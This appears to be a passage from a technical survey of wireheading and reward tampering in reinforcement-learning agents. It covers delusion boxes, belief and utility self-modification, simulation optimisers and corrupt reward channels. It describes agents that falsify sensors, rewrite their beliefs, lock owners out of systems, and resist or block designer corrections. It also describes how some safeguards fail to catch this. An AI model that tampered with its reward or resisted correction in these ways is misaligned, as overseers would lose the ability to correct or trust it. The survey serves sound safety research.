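Both examples reward the agent for accurate guesses, which gives it an unusually direct reason to keep its sensors working. Hibbard acknowledges that an agent in a deterministic world would no longer need to observe anything once it had learned an accurate model. It would then have no reason to use the delusion box or to avoid it. He argues by example and doesn't claim to prove his case for a broad class of agents.

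*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) discusses what wireheading means for an agent without a reward signal. The rat that presses a bar to stimulate its own brain corresponds exactly to a reinforcement-learning agent that uses the delusion box to raise its reward, but agents without reward have no exact equivalent. Hibbard thinks the natural way to extend the term to these agents is to count their use of the delusion box as wireheading, and his claim that model-based agents avoid wireheading depends on that definition.

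The same note concedes that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. That is true, but a model can also be accurate about everything except the sensor, and an agent with such a model could function well for a long time before the error mattered.

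### Scoring beliefs about the state

Some invented numbers for the surveillance agent show what Hibbard's change achieves. Suppose a crime happens on 30% of nights, or 10% if the agent sends out a patrol. The designer values a night without crime at 1 and a night with crime at 0. The cameras detect every crime while they are on, and the agent knows all of this.

| What the agent scores | Patrol, cameras on | No patrol, cameras off | Patrol, cameras off |
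|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if it sees no crime | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Its probability that there was no crime | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 if it thinks crime is less likely than not | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that scores its observations turns off the cameras and skips the patrol. If it instead scores its estimate of the probability that the night is quiet, it sends the patrol, because it knows that a dark screen isn't evidence of a quiet night.

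This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers, for much the same reason that the integrated Bayesian predictor removes the direct incentive to corrupt data. Under a policy π, the average score is

Σ P(h | π) P(z | h) u(z), summed over h and z.

Summing over the histories h leaves Σ P(z | π) u(z). Observations no longer appear in the formula, so they matter only if they help the agent improve the world. As before, the agent must use the same probabilities for planning and for interpreting what it sees. The proof also assumes that the belief used to compute the score has not been tampered with, and an agent that can alter its own belief state could violate this assumption.

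The last row of the table shows why the form of the score matters. The score in that row also depends only on the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct. But a dark screen leaves the probability of crime at 0.3 or less, which is below one half, so the agent gets the full score every night. With the cameras on, it would sometimes learn that a crime had happened and score 0. The proof doesn't apply here because the score isn't an average of u over the possible states. A designer who rewards an agent for being confident that all is well, or for not believing that something is wrong, can give it a reason to avoid bad news.

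### Utility functions that ignore the sensor

Everitt and Hutter give a short formal version of Hibbard's argument. It covers utility functions that depend only on the inner state, written x here, and ignore d_s. For such a function, Theorem 22 says that

V_u(a) = Σ B(x | a) u(x), summed over x.

The proof starts with Σ B(x, d_s | a) u(x). Since u(x) does not depend on d_s, summing over d_s turns B(x, d_s | a) into B(x | a), so the agent gains nothing by changing d_s. The same proof works for any other part of the state that u does not depend on, including the condition of a camera.

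Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that his model-based functions differ in spirit from theirs, though they think a similar argument covers both. The conclusions differ slightly. In Hibbard's examples the agent actively protects its sensors, whereas under Theorem 22 it is only indifferent to them. The surveillance agent, for example, doesn't care whether its cameras are on or off, because a patrol is worth 0.9 either way. It would prefer to leave them on if the pictures helped it direct the patrol.

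For functions that nearly ignore the sensor, Theorem 25 gives the bound of ε described earlier. Since an honest action already leaves the sensor intact, the agent will choose a corrupt action only if this makes the inner state worse by less than ε on average, as measured by its own utility function. In the surveillance example, an agent whose function has ε = 0.02 wouldn't turn off the cameras and cancel the patrol, because doing so lowers the value of the inner state by 0.2.

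Both theorems use the agent's own forecast B. If the agent wrongly believes that a dark screen means less crime, B(x | a) will include that error and the agent will turn off the cameras, even if its utility function depends only on crime.

### Candidates that want the sensor to read high

Some of a value learner's candidate utility functions may depend on the sensor. One is the reading function d_s(u′(s)) from Everitt and Hutter's Example 23, which assigns value to the reported reward itself. They call it direct wireheading when an agent corrupts its sensor to satisfy a function like this.

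Every ordinary candidate u can have a counterpart of this kind, which values state s at d_s(u(s)). When the sensor is intact, u and its counterpart predict the same reward, so the evidence cannot distinguish them. When the sensor is distorted, the evaluator assigns u*(s) but the agent observes d_s(u*(s)), as the counterpart of the true utility function u* predicts. Evidence can therefore rule out u* but cannot rule out its counterpart.

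Two rewards can be enough to corrupt the agent's goals. Suppose the chess agent gives a probability of 0.66 to u1, under which losing is bad, 0.33 to u2, under which losing is good, and 0.01 to the counterpart of u1, under which the sensor reading matters. The agent loses a game while its sensor is accidentally jammed at 1. The reward of 1 rules out u1, which is the true function. After the sensor is repaired, the agent loses again and gets a reward of -1, which rules out u2. Only the counterpart fits both rewards, so the agent is now certain that it should care about the sensor reading.

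Everitt and Hutter hope that functions like this will have too little prior weight to affect what the agent does. Suppose one of them has a weight of 0.01 and honest play is worth 0.6 under every candidate. Corrupting the sensor is worth 1 under the reading function and 0.6 - c under all the others, where c is the harm that the corruption does. An agent that averages over its present beliefs values corruption at

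0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (0.6 - c) = 0.604 - 0.99c.

This is more than 0.6 if c is below 0.004/0.99, or about 0.004, so the agent corrupts its sensor only if c is that small.

The limit applies only to the average harm under the other candidates. If nearly all of them are unaffected by the corruption, the harm under the true function can be much larger than the average. Suppose that the true function has a weight of 0.0099 and its value falls by 0.4, while the values of the rest do not fall. The expected loss is 0.0099 × 0.4 = 0.00396, which is less than the expected gain of 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, so the agent goes ahead.

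The limit on the harm the agent will accept can also grow as it learns. If the reading function has weight w and honest play is worth v, the agent accepts any harm below w(1 - v)/(1 - w). Suppose v is 0.6, and the true function starts with a weight of 0.09, its reading counterpart with 0.01 and a group of other candidates with 0.90. Honest rewards eventually eliminate the group, which raises the counterpart's weight to 0.1. The agent will then accept a harm of up to 0.1 × 0.4/0.9, or about 0.044, 11 times as much as before.

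The agent has a still stronger incentive to corrupt its sensor if the corruption lasts. If it can jam the sensor once and then go on playing honestly, the reading function gains 0.4 at every later step, which adds 0.004 per step to the agent's expected utility. With a discount factor of 0.99, the increases in expected utility add up to 0.4, so the agent would accept a one-off harm of up to about 0.4 under the other candidates. Everitt and Hutter's model covers only one step, but any agent that keeps its sensor for more than one decision would face the same choice.

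### Whether the consistency test catches this

In the example with a weight of 0.01, corrupting the sensor fails the test because B and C assign different probabilities to the reward. Corrupting the sensor is worth 1, the maximum, under the reading function, so the sensor must read 1 in every resulting state. B therefore gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1 in all of them. C would do the same only if every candidate valued every one of those states at 1, but the other candidates value them at 0.6 - c on average, which is below 1 however small c is. If all the others value these states below 1, C gives a reward of 1 a probability of just 0.01, so the action would fail even a lenient version of the test.

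However, the test can't detect the corruption once the reading function is the only candidate left, as it is after the two losses in the chess example. An accidental fault can therefore disable the test that should have prevented deliberate corruption.

Falsified observations can also defeat the test. Suppose the agent's description of the state only summarizes what its camera shows. The agent loses the game, but it replaces the picture with one of a won position and sets the reward to 1. Every reasonable candidate gives a won position a utility of 1, so the predicted reward is 1 under both C and B. They agree because the agent applies both to the wrong state. This can't happen in Everitt and Hutter's model, where s is the true state by definition, but it could happen in a system that learns its own representation of the world.

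### Corrections and restricted plans

People may notice the deception even if the agent can't detect it from its own calculations. If the surveillance agent turns off its cameras, residents will still report burglaries, and a reward predictor that keeps learning from them can start to score dark screens low. As in the earlier stealing example, an agent with the dynamic reward function may foresee this correction and never turn off the cameras, while one with the stationary function stops turning them off only after the predictor has been corrected.

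This defence needs people who can see the world without the agent's cameras, and a predictor that can tell a falsified history from an accurate one. The history includes the agent's actions, so the predictor can learn to penalise the command that turns off the cameras. But it may not recognise a different method that produces the same picture, such as playing an old recording of an empty street. People would have to discover each new method and correct the predictor again, and the agent may also have a reason to influence what they report.

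Another remedy, which Everitt and Hutter call action-observation grounding, restricts the plans that the agent considers. It aims to tie them to the agent's original action and observation channels. We can picture the agent forecasting each plan's results as if its sensors would keep working as they do now. It would then expect to see crime on 30% of nights without a patrol even if it had turned off the cameras, so it would gain nothing by turning them off.

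A forecast of this kind is deliberately wrong about tampering. The agent plans as if its cameras can't break, so it has no reason to protect them from vandals. It also has no reason to install better ones. The restriction also doesn't help with observations that are misleading but unaltered. The vacuum cleaner that points its sensors at the clean part of the room is using its original channel normally. So is a self-driving car in another of Everitt and Hutter's examples, which finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived.

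Everitt and Hutter also consider giving the reward function its own observation channel. A camera that only the reward function uses could keep filming the street after the surveillance agent turned off the others. This removes the agent's incentive to tamper with its own cameras, but gives it a reason to tamper with the new one.

### Rewards that the agent never perceives

Kosoy's essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* starts from the observation that people often care about things they never see. Someone who donates to a malaria charity, for example, usually can't see whether the donation saved a life. In Kosoy's framework, the agent likewise never perceives its reward directly. It can estimate the reward at any time by running an experiment, though it may have to give something up to do so.

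Attaching rewards to hidden states isn't enough. Suppose two hidden states look identical, but one is worth 1 and the other 0. The agent has two actions and doesn't know which leads to the valuable state. No experiment could reveal this, so the agent can't learn to do better than chance.

One might replace the hidden reward with its expected value given the agent's beliefs, much as Hibbard does. Kosoy shows that this preserves the expected utility of every policy but hides the agent's failure to learn. If both possibilities are equally likely, the agent expects 1/2 per step whatever it does, while an agent that knew the truth could get 1. After the replacement, even the best-informed agent appears to get only 1/2, so the calculation no longer shows the loss.

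Kosoy therefore defines states by their observable consequences. Two situations count as the same state if every course of action would produce the same observations with the same probabilities. The reward must be a continuous function of this state, and the reward of a random mixture of two states must be the corresponding weighted average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that every such reward can be measured by an experiment that is certain to end and is correct on average, and that every such experiment defines a reward of this kind.

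To illustrate this, Kosoy imagines a paperclip-making agent with a closed box full of scrap metal. Levers on the outside control machinery that can bend the metal, and a shutter covers the only window. Opening the shutter lets the agent see what it has made, but also starts the machinery, which ruins the result. The agent must therefore open the shutter occasionally to learn which levers work, and otherwise keep it closed, even though it can't see the paperclips. A reinforcement learner rewarded for seeing paperclips would keep opening the shutter.

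This separates reward from perception, but the agent could still tamper with the experiment. If the experiment is to look through the window, the agent could put a convincing picture of paperclips behind it. The experiment would give a high result, so the reward in that state would be high by definition. The designer has to choose an experiment that is hard to tamper with.

Under this definition, if the agent could replace the world with a permanent fake that no later experiment could detect, the fake and the real world would count as the same state and get the same reward. Kosoy's broader class of rewards can also depend on what the agent has done and seen so far. These rewards could differ between the fake and the real world, because the agent's history would include building the fake.

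The framework has trouble when the agent stops observing. Kosoy gives the example of a bodyguard robot that could block a bullet with its own body. If all the robot's observations look the same after its destruction, its destruction is a single state with a single reward, whether or not the person survives. Kosoy's learning guarantee also assumes that the agent can't make irreversible mistakes of this kind.

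Wyeth and Hutter allow more freedom here, because their version of AIXI can assign utility to histories that end. The bodyguard's utility could depend on what it saw before it was destroyed, such as whether the person was already running to safety. Their agent has an optimal policy whenever the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference. Hibbard's utility meets this condition if the agent discounts the future, but so does the utility of Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which uses the delusion box. Wyeth and Hutter don't discuss self-delusion, and their result doesn't help a designer tell which utility functions encourage it.

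Wyeth and Hutter show that a designer has to decide how to value what the agent will no longer observe. In one example, a cautious action gives a reward of 1 at every step, while a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the history. Each step counts half as much as the one before. If rewards stop when the history ends, always taking the risk is worth 2/3 and always being cautious is worth 1. They also consider treating the missing part of a history as unknown and assuming the worst possible reward, which is 1 per step in this example. The risky policy is then worth 4/3 and becomes the better choice.

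## Changing the process that updates beliefs

The proofs so far assume that the agent will update its utility belief C by Bayes' rule. In a physical agent, C is stored as numbers in memory and Bayes' rule is implemented in code, so an agent that can act on the machine it runs on may be able to change either.

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, imagine a cleaning agent that gets more reward the tidier it believes a room is. If it can edit its own memory, it can overwrite the stored belief with the one that brings the most reward. It can also replace the updating rule with a routine that takes every observation as evidence of a tidy room. If it has a separate reward predictor, it can swap the predictor for a program that gives everything the maximum reward.

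### Becoming certain that losing is good

The chess agent gives a probability of 2/3 to u1, under which losing is worth -1, and 1/3 to u2, under which losing is worth 1. Suppose that it can lose the game and also rewrite its belief so that u2 has a probability of 1. It leaves the sensor alone. By the rewritten belief, the lost game is worth

0 × (-1) + 1 × 1 = 1.

Under the present belief, the same game is worth only -1/3, like any other loss. Neutral play is worth 0 under both beliefs. So the agent rewrites its belief if it judges the result by the belief it will have afterwards, and plays neutrally if it judges by the belief it has now.

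Suppose the agent rewrites its belief before the referee reports the loss, giving u2 a probability of 0.999 and u1 the other 0.001. If the updating rule still works, a reward of -1 will rule out u2 and make the agent certain of u1. The agent expects this to happen with probability 2/3, so the loss is again worth only -1/3. To keep the false belief, the agent has to rewrite its memory after the reward arrives or disable the updating rule as well.

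The VRL formula scores a state by C(u | s, r), the belief after the reward. On paper, this is simply the result of Bayes' rule. In a machine that can rewrite itself, the result of Bayes' rule and the belief that ends up in memory can differ:

| What the agent does | Value by its present belief | Value by the belief Bayes' rule would give | Value by the belief it will actually hold |
|---|---|---|---|
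| Plays neutrally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loses honestly | -1/3 | -1/3 | -1/3 |
| Loses with the sensor fixed at 1 | -1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Loses and then rewrites its belief | -1/3 | -1/3 | 1 |

An agent's incentive to tamper depends on which belief about utility it uses to evaluate future outcomes. If it uses its present belief, it gains nothing by rewriting that belief or forging rewards, but it also has no reason to learn. If it uses the belief that Bayes' rule produces, it has a reason to learn and no reason to rewrite its belief, although it still needs some protection against forged rewards.

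The consistency test doesn't protect against rewriting. The sensor is intact, so B and C give every reward the same probability and the action passes. The average-posterior condition would detect the rewrite only if the designer computed it from a forecast of what the agent's memory will contain. The probability of u2 would then average 1 instead of 1/3. The two conditions are equivalent only when Bayes' rule produces the posterior.

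### Agents that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can modify themselves with every action. In one model, the agent chooses its next policy, the rule that selects its actions from its history. In the other, it chooses its next utility function. Both models overstate what a real agent could do, since they allow any change at any time. If an agent with this much power leaves itself unchanged, a less capable one should too.

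Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because a single policy can already specify how to respond to new experience. But an agent can modify itself by accident, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and breaks its computer, which changes its future policy.

The main example is a chess program that plays through a text interface. The program discovers a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move. The command would replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the program submits it depends on how it values the future. Here, u_t is the program's utility function at time t, h_k is its history up to step k, and γ is the discount factor.

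- A hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have by then. It maximises the expected value of u_{t+1}(h_t) + γ u_{t+2}(h_{t+1}) + …
- An ignorant agent scores every step by its present utility function, u_t(h_t) + γ u_t(h_{t+1}) + …, and makes its forecast as if it will always follow its present policy.
- A realistic agent uses its present utility function too, but its forecast takes account of how any modification will change its later actions.

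Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose a win is worth 1 and any other result is worth 0. The program wins 60% of its games, and each game counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The program can play the first game normally while submitting the command. After that it will have no reason to play well and will win only 10% of its games.

| Agent | Keeps its utility function | Replaces it |
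|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6/(1 - 0.9) = 6 | 1/(1 - 0.9) = 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 - 0.9) = 1.5 |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each type of agent. A hedonistic agent always has an optimal policy that changes its utility function to give the maximum value whatever the agent does. It may then try only to survive so that it keeps receiving that value, which could make it hard to stop. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may seriously damage itself by accident. A realistic agent makes only harmless modifications.

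The proof of the last result works one step at a time. Suppose the realistic agent considers switching to a policy that would act worse, by its current utility function, after some observation. The agent assigns every possible observation a positive probability, so the switch would lower its expected utility, and an optimal agent won't make it. Any policy it adopts must therefore choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function, and the same argument applies to the next step.

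Hibbard had already proved a similar result for an agent that modifies itself only when doing so is strictly better. His result shows that some optimal policy leaves the utility function alone, but ignorant agents also have such a policy. The later theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. This matters for safety because a designer usually can't choose which of several optimal policies the agent will find.

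The realistic agent's utility function doesn't need a penalty for self-modification. This is useful because some modifications are beneficial, such as rewriting code to run faster, and a designer would have trouble listing which ones to permit.

However, the theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. It also covers only changes to the agent itself. A realistic agent might still alter the chess program so that it reports a win.

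Neither model lets the agent modify its beliefs, so applying the results to VRL is an extension, though a fairly direct one for the utility belief C. A VRL agent that judges states by its current C in effect has the utility function Σ C(u) u(s), summed over u, so rewriting C changes that function. In the chess example, the rewrite raises the utility of losing from -1/3 to 1. Changing the predictive belief B affects what the agent expects to happen, and the 2016 theorems don't cover that kind of change.

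### Evaluating simulations with the present reward function

The same idea underlies simulation optimisation, which can protect a reward function or reward predictor. Everitt and Hutter say Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to use it, in a design called the Gödel machine. The machine can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will be beneficial.

An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the expected value of

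u_RL = Σ γ^k r_k, summed over future steps k.

A simulation optimiser uses its present reward function R_t instead:

u_SO = Σ γ^k R_t(h_k), summed over future steps k.

The second formula doesn't include later reward signals or reward functions, and the agent can't change R_t because it is already set when the agent chooses its action.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the difference with an imaginary program that administers computer systems. Its reward function measures how well a system runs and how secure it is. The program finds a variable in memory that matches its own reward almost perfectly. It raises the variable far beyond its normal range, then starts encrypting the whole system so that no one can lower the value. A simulation optimiser would instead use its present reward function to evaluate a future in which the owner can't use the system. If that future scores poorly, the optimiser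 has no reason to bring it about.

This requires an agent that can separate its forecast from its evaluation. Many practical reinforcement learners are model-free, meaning they estimate the reward each action will lead to without an explicit model of the world. Everitt and Hutter see no way to separate forecast from evaluation in such an agent, and leave open whether a model-free simulation optimiser is possible.

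Simulation optimisers differ in whether they foresee changes to themselves. A self-corruption aware agent predicts what will happen if it adopts a policy now, including the chance that something later changes the policy. A self-corruption unaware agent predicts what would happen if it followed the policy forever. The realistic agent is self-corruption aware, and the ignorant agent is unaware.

Awareness alone doesn't protect a reward function. An aware agent that maximises the reward signal will want to keep maximising it, but it won't mind if the function that produces the signal changes, and it might change the function itself. An aware simulation optimiser does protect its reward function, because a different function would lead its future self to act in ways that score poorly under its present one.

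### A reason to stop learning

An aware simulation optimiser has a reason to block new data that will change the reward function. To the agent, a correction from its designers looks much like a hacker's attack, since both would make its future self pursue something else.

The pencil robot shows how strong this motive can be. It currently estimates that each batch is worth 3 if it always makes paperclips, but only 2.86 on average if its choice of what to make depends on the supervisor's answer.

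The difference is only 0.14 per batch, but it lasts as long as the robot keeps working. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total loss is 0.14/(1 - 0.99) = 14. The robot would give up more than four batches of paperclips to keep the supervisor's answer from reaching its reward predictor, even though an honest answer would let it make the right product every time.

The robot could disable the predictor's learning or incapacitate the supervisor. Everitt and Hutter regard both as serious risks, so they recommend the stationary reward function only for unaware agents. They also expect an aware agent to resist an upgrade to its reward predictor, because a better predictor would give it a different goal.

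Everitt and colleagues list the same drawback for the realistic agent in their 2016 paper. If the designers made a mistake in the first utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If the agent is supposed to learn its utility function over time, it will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. Designers also often make an agent explore by trying random actions, so that it doesn't settle on a false model of the world. The realistic agent may stop exploring, because these actions usually lower expected utility by its own estimate.

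Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, compare these designs in a small grid world containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area and leave rocks out of it. By mistake, the first reward function pays 1 for each rock and -1 for each diamond. The agent gets the correct reward function if it passes the user's square, and it can change either payment itself by stepping on a special square. They work out what an optimal agent of each kind would do:

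| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it receives | Sets both payments to 1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present reward function and is aware | Avoids the user and both special squares, then collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function and is unaware | Doesn't avoid the user, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds |
| Learns the intended reward function directly | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

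The aware agent never tampers with its reward function, but it still does the wrong task because it avoids the correction.

### Ways to keep the agent learning

The simplest way to make an agent accept corrections is to make it unaware that it can be changed. But an unaware agent won't keep hackers out, and it may damage its own reward function while upgrading its software. It has no incentive to improve itself, since it doesn't expect to benefit from a better future policy. It may also build other machines to help it, which can keep pursuing the old goal after people have corrected the original agent.

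Designers may create either type of agent without meaning to. Everitt and colleagues report that Q-learning may naturally produce unaware agents, while some versions of a similar algorithm, SARSA, may produce aware ones. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available actions will follow it. SARSA uses the actions that the agent actually takes, so its estimates can include the effects of a later change to the agent. Making an aware agent unaware is also harder than the reverse, because only the aware agent will resist the change.

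Another approach is to treat the intended reward function as a fixed but unknown fact, as the integrated Bayesian predictor does. The agent can then be aware and still welcome new data, because learning more helps it reach a goal that never changes. The designer has to specify how the data depend on the intended reward function, because the agent never observes the intended rewards and so can't learn this relationship from experience. If the designer specifies it wrongly, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. An agent that values information may also go too far to get it, such as by forcefully interrogating the user.

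The counterfactual reward function doesn't require anyone to specify that relationship, because the agent can learn to predict the default feedback. But a poorly chosen default policy can make the agent ignore a real correction, as with the pencil robot.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two of these approaches. The agent plans for what its learning process will teach it, but is unaware of possible changes to the process itself. If the learning starts to go wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent won't resist. But the agent also has no reason to defend its learning process against anyone else who wants to replace it.

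All these arguments depend on further assumptions. One is that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines can inspect it, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. For an aware agent, the reward function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might change it just to see how the user reacts.

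### The easy and the hard problem

Abram Demski, who studies agents that are part of their own environment, distinguishes an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. The easy problem arises when someone has already built a suitable evaluator and the agent plans to maximise the evaluator's output, because the agent can then gain by breaking the evaluator. The solution is for the agent to use its current evaluator directly to judge possible futures. Replacing the evaluator with one that always gives the highest score would then bring no benefit, because the current evaluator would still be the one scoring that future.

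The hard problem is to give the agent a stable goal when nobody can build the evaluator. For example, a designer may want the agent to satisfy a person without giving it a reason to make that person easier to satisfy. Simulation optimisation solves only the easy problem, in which the evaluator can be built. In the hard problem, the current evaluator is an estimate that needs to improve, and protecting it from change also protects its mistakes. Value learners such as VRL are attempts at the hard problem.

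One objection to this framing is that a trained agent need not care about reward. Reward shapes behaviour during training, and an agent that first learned to care about diamonds might keep caring about them after finding out how its training works. It could even set its own learning rate to zero to keep that goal. The counterargument is that training can't reliably favour such an agent, because an equally capable agent that cares about the reward process itself will earn at least as much reward, including when the process is wrong about diamonds.

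### When the reward depends on a belief

Hibbard proposed computing utility from the agent's model of the world. This removes the motive to falsify observations, but the agent could tamper with the model instead. Everitt and colleagues examine agents of this kind, in which a predictive model summarises everything the agent has seen as a list of numbers, called a belief state, and a reward function scores that list.

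Different models can represent the same belief in different ways. Suppose the surveillance agent's belief state is (0.9, 0.1), and its reward function uses the first number as the probability of a quiet night. If further training reverses the order, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9). The reward function then gives a score of 0.1 to a night that is probably quiet, so the agent will prefer nights with crime.

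An aware agent can foresee this problem and may try to protect its predictive model from changes, even those from further training. It could instead let the model change, and update the reward function to match. An unaware agent has no reason to influence its future models, provided that the reward function stays fixed, the model is private, and the agent plans as if its future self won't treat a change in the model as information about the world.

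This removes a motive for tampering with beliefs, but the reward function must still interpret the belief state correctly. If it misinterprets some belief states, the agent can aim for them. The belief state must also contain the relevant information. A model that learns only to predict observations need not track whether the task is done unless some possible observation would reveal it.

Majha and colleagues are less confident that such an agent would leave its beliefs alone. They classify wireheading by which part of the agent it changes:

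| Target | Included in their experiments? |
|---|---|
| Reward signal | Yes |
| Reward function | Yes |
| Observations | Yes |
| Function that produces observations | Yes |
| Stored belief | No |
| Function that updates beliefs | No |

It is unclear whether exact Bayesian updating would give the agent any opportunity or incentive to interfere with its beliefs. A real agent can usually only approximate Bayes' rule.

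The two papers reach different conclusions largely because they assume different evaluators. The cleaning agent's reward depends on whatever belief it will hold, so it can increase its reward by editing its memory. The agents that Everitt and colleagues describe score the future using the belief that their present model would produce, so they gain nothing by editing theirs. Both papers include diagrams of what the agent can affect. These diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't establish one. An arrow from the agent's actions to its memory shows only that it could edit the memory.

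The experiments used AIXIjs, a program that runs approximations of AIXI in small grid worlds. The agent knows the layout but not the location of a dispenser that sometimes gives a reward. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and focuses on the most promising. One version of the program already included a blue tile that sets every later reward to about 10^16, the largest whole number the software can handle safely. Majha and colleagues added three versions, in which the tile changes the reward function, the observations or the function that produces observations.

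In grids from 7 to 20 squares wide, the agents went to the tile and wireheaded in all four versions. They sometimes missed the opportunity, but wireheaded consistently once they planned far enough ahead. Majha and colleagues give no success rates. Theory predicts this result for an agent that maximises its future reward, and the agents could tamper just by taking a few steps to the tile. No agent's reward depended on its beliefs, so these experiments don't settle the disagreement about belief tampering.

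### Predicting changes to oneself

An aware agent has to predict how its actions will affect its own code, which AIXI can't do. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player affects the game only by pressing buttons, and nothing in the game can rewrite the player. AIXI likewise plans as if nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy, which makes it an ignorant agent in the 2016 paper's terms.

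The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter study a version called joint AIXI, which uses a single probability distribution over the whole sequence of actions and observations. The agent treats its actions as evidence, so hypotheses that predict those actions well gain weight.

Joint AIXI's probabilities don't always add up to 1, which can prevent it from learning even a very simple environment. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and receives that number as its reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes lastingly confident that the reward will match the action. Rescaling its probabilities so that they always add up to 1 fixes this and lets it learn any deterministic environment in the class they consider.

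The failure occurs when an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and might never choose a sequence that causes the failure, so the proof doesn't show that it would fail in practice. The paper also doesn't discuss wireheading. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that Wyeth and Hutter use joint AIXI to illustrate this approach's problems, not to propose a good design.

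Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which can reason about environments that contain agents as powerful as itself. It uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. Reflective AIXI can therefore predict its own behaviour. But its definition still assumes unlimited computing power, so an upgrade that makes it faster has no obvious value to it. They leave open how such an agent would treat repeated improvements to its own code.

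## When the assumed reward channel differs from the real one

An agent that doesn't tamper with its sensors, memory or code can still pursue the wrong goal if its reward channel already has an unnoticed fault. The agent seeks the states where rewards look best, and some states look best only because the channel is wrong there.

### Calibrating on a trusted sensor

The consistency test needs a utility belief C that agrees with the predictive belief B wherever the channel is intact. Everitt and Hutter propose to derive C from B, using a few states in which the designer is sure that the sensor works. In such a state s, the prior over candidate functions has to reproduce the reward probabilities that B already contains:

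B(r_i | s) = Σ C(u_j) C(r_i | s, u_j), summed over the candidates u_j.

Each reward r_i has one equation. The last factor is 1 if u_j gives the state a utility of r_i, and 0 otherwise. Together the equations can be written as b = Mc, where b lists the known reward probabilities, c the unknown prior weights, and M the ones and zeros. If M is square and invertible, the solution is c = M⁻¹b. Otherwise the designer can use the least-squares solution, c = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀb.

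Suppose the chess agent's B comes from records of 300 lost games, played for many different owners. Most owners wanted the agent to win, but some wanted it to let a child win. The reward was -1 after 200 of the losses and 1 after the other 100. In the losing state, u1 predicts -1 and u2 predicts 1, so the equations give u1 a weight of 2/3 and u2 a weight of 1/3. These weights are the prior used in the earlier examples. The neutral state, where both candidates predict 0, would show only that the weights add up to 1.

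If the trusted sensor has a fault that turns 30% of the -1 rewards into 1, the same 300 games produce 140 rewards of -1 and 160 of 1, and the weights become 0.47 and 0.53. Losing is now worth (160 - 140)/300, or about 0.07, while the neutral state is worth 0, so the agent loses on purpose without tampering with anything. If the sensor misreads a share p of the -1 rewards, the weight of u1 is 2/3 × (1 - p), so the agent prefers losing once p exceeds 25%.

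The consistency test can't detect this, because the designer has fitted C to the faulty readings. The test may even hinder a repair. If someone installs a working sensor and the agent predicts its readings correctly, the probability of a reward of -1 after a loss is 2/3 under B but 0.47 under C. Because these probabilities differ, losing fails the test with the working sensor, even though it passes with the faulty one.

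Some faults would show up in the calculation. If b were 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 for rewards of -1, 0 and 1, least squares would return weights of 0.6 and 0.3, which don't add up to 1. A careful designer would then know that either the sensor or the list of candidates was wrong, but not which. Everitt and Hutter leave open what to do when no prior fits exactly. The 30% fault is harder to detect because its weights look normal.

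### Corrupt-reward decision processes

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies this kind of error over many steps. It starts from a Markov decision process in which every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and adds a corruption function that maps each state's true reward to the reward the agent observes there. The paper calls the result a corrupt reward MDP. The corruption function is the self-delusion function d_s under another name, and the true reward corresponds to the inner reward.

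In this formalism, the agent always knows which state it is in, and a given state always distorts the reward in the same way. The agent can enter a state where the reward is distorted, but it can't change the distortion. A hijacked reward channel is a set of states in which the observed reward is far from the true one. The formalism also covers errors that no one would call wireheading. In a hypothetical example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In a real case, an agent in a boat-racing game found that it could score highly by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

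Many reinforcement learning methods can handle a noisy reward because the noise averages out. The boat's score was too high on every lap, so more laps would not have corrected the error.

To measure how badly an agent does, Everitt and colleagues use regret, the true reward that it misses by not knowing its environment in advance. If G_t(μ, π) is the expected total true reward of policy π in environment μ over t steps, then

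Reg(μ, π, t) = max G_t(μ, π′) - G_t(μ, π), with the maximum over all policies π′.

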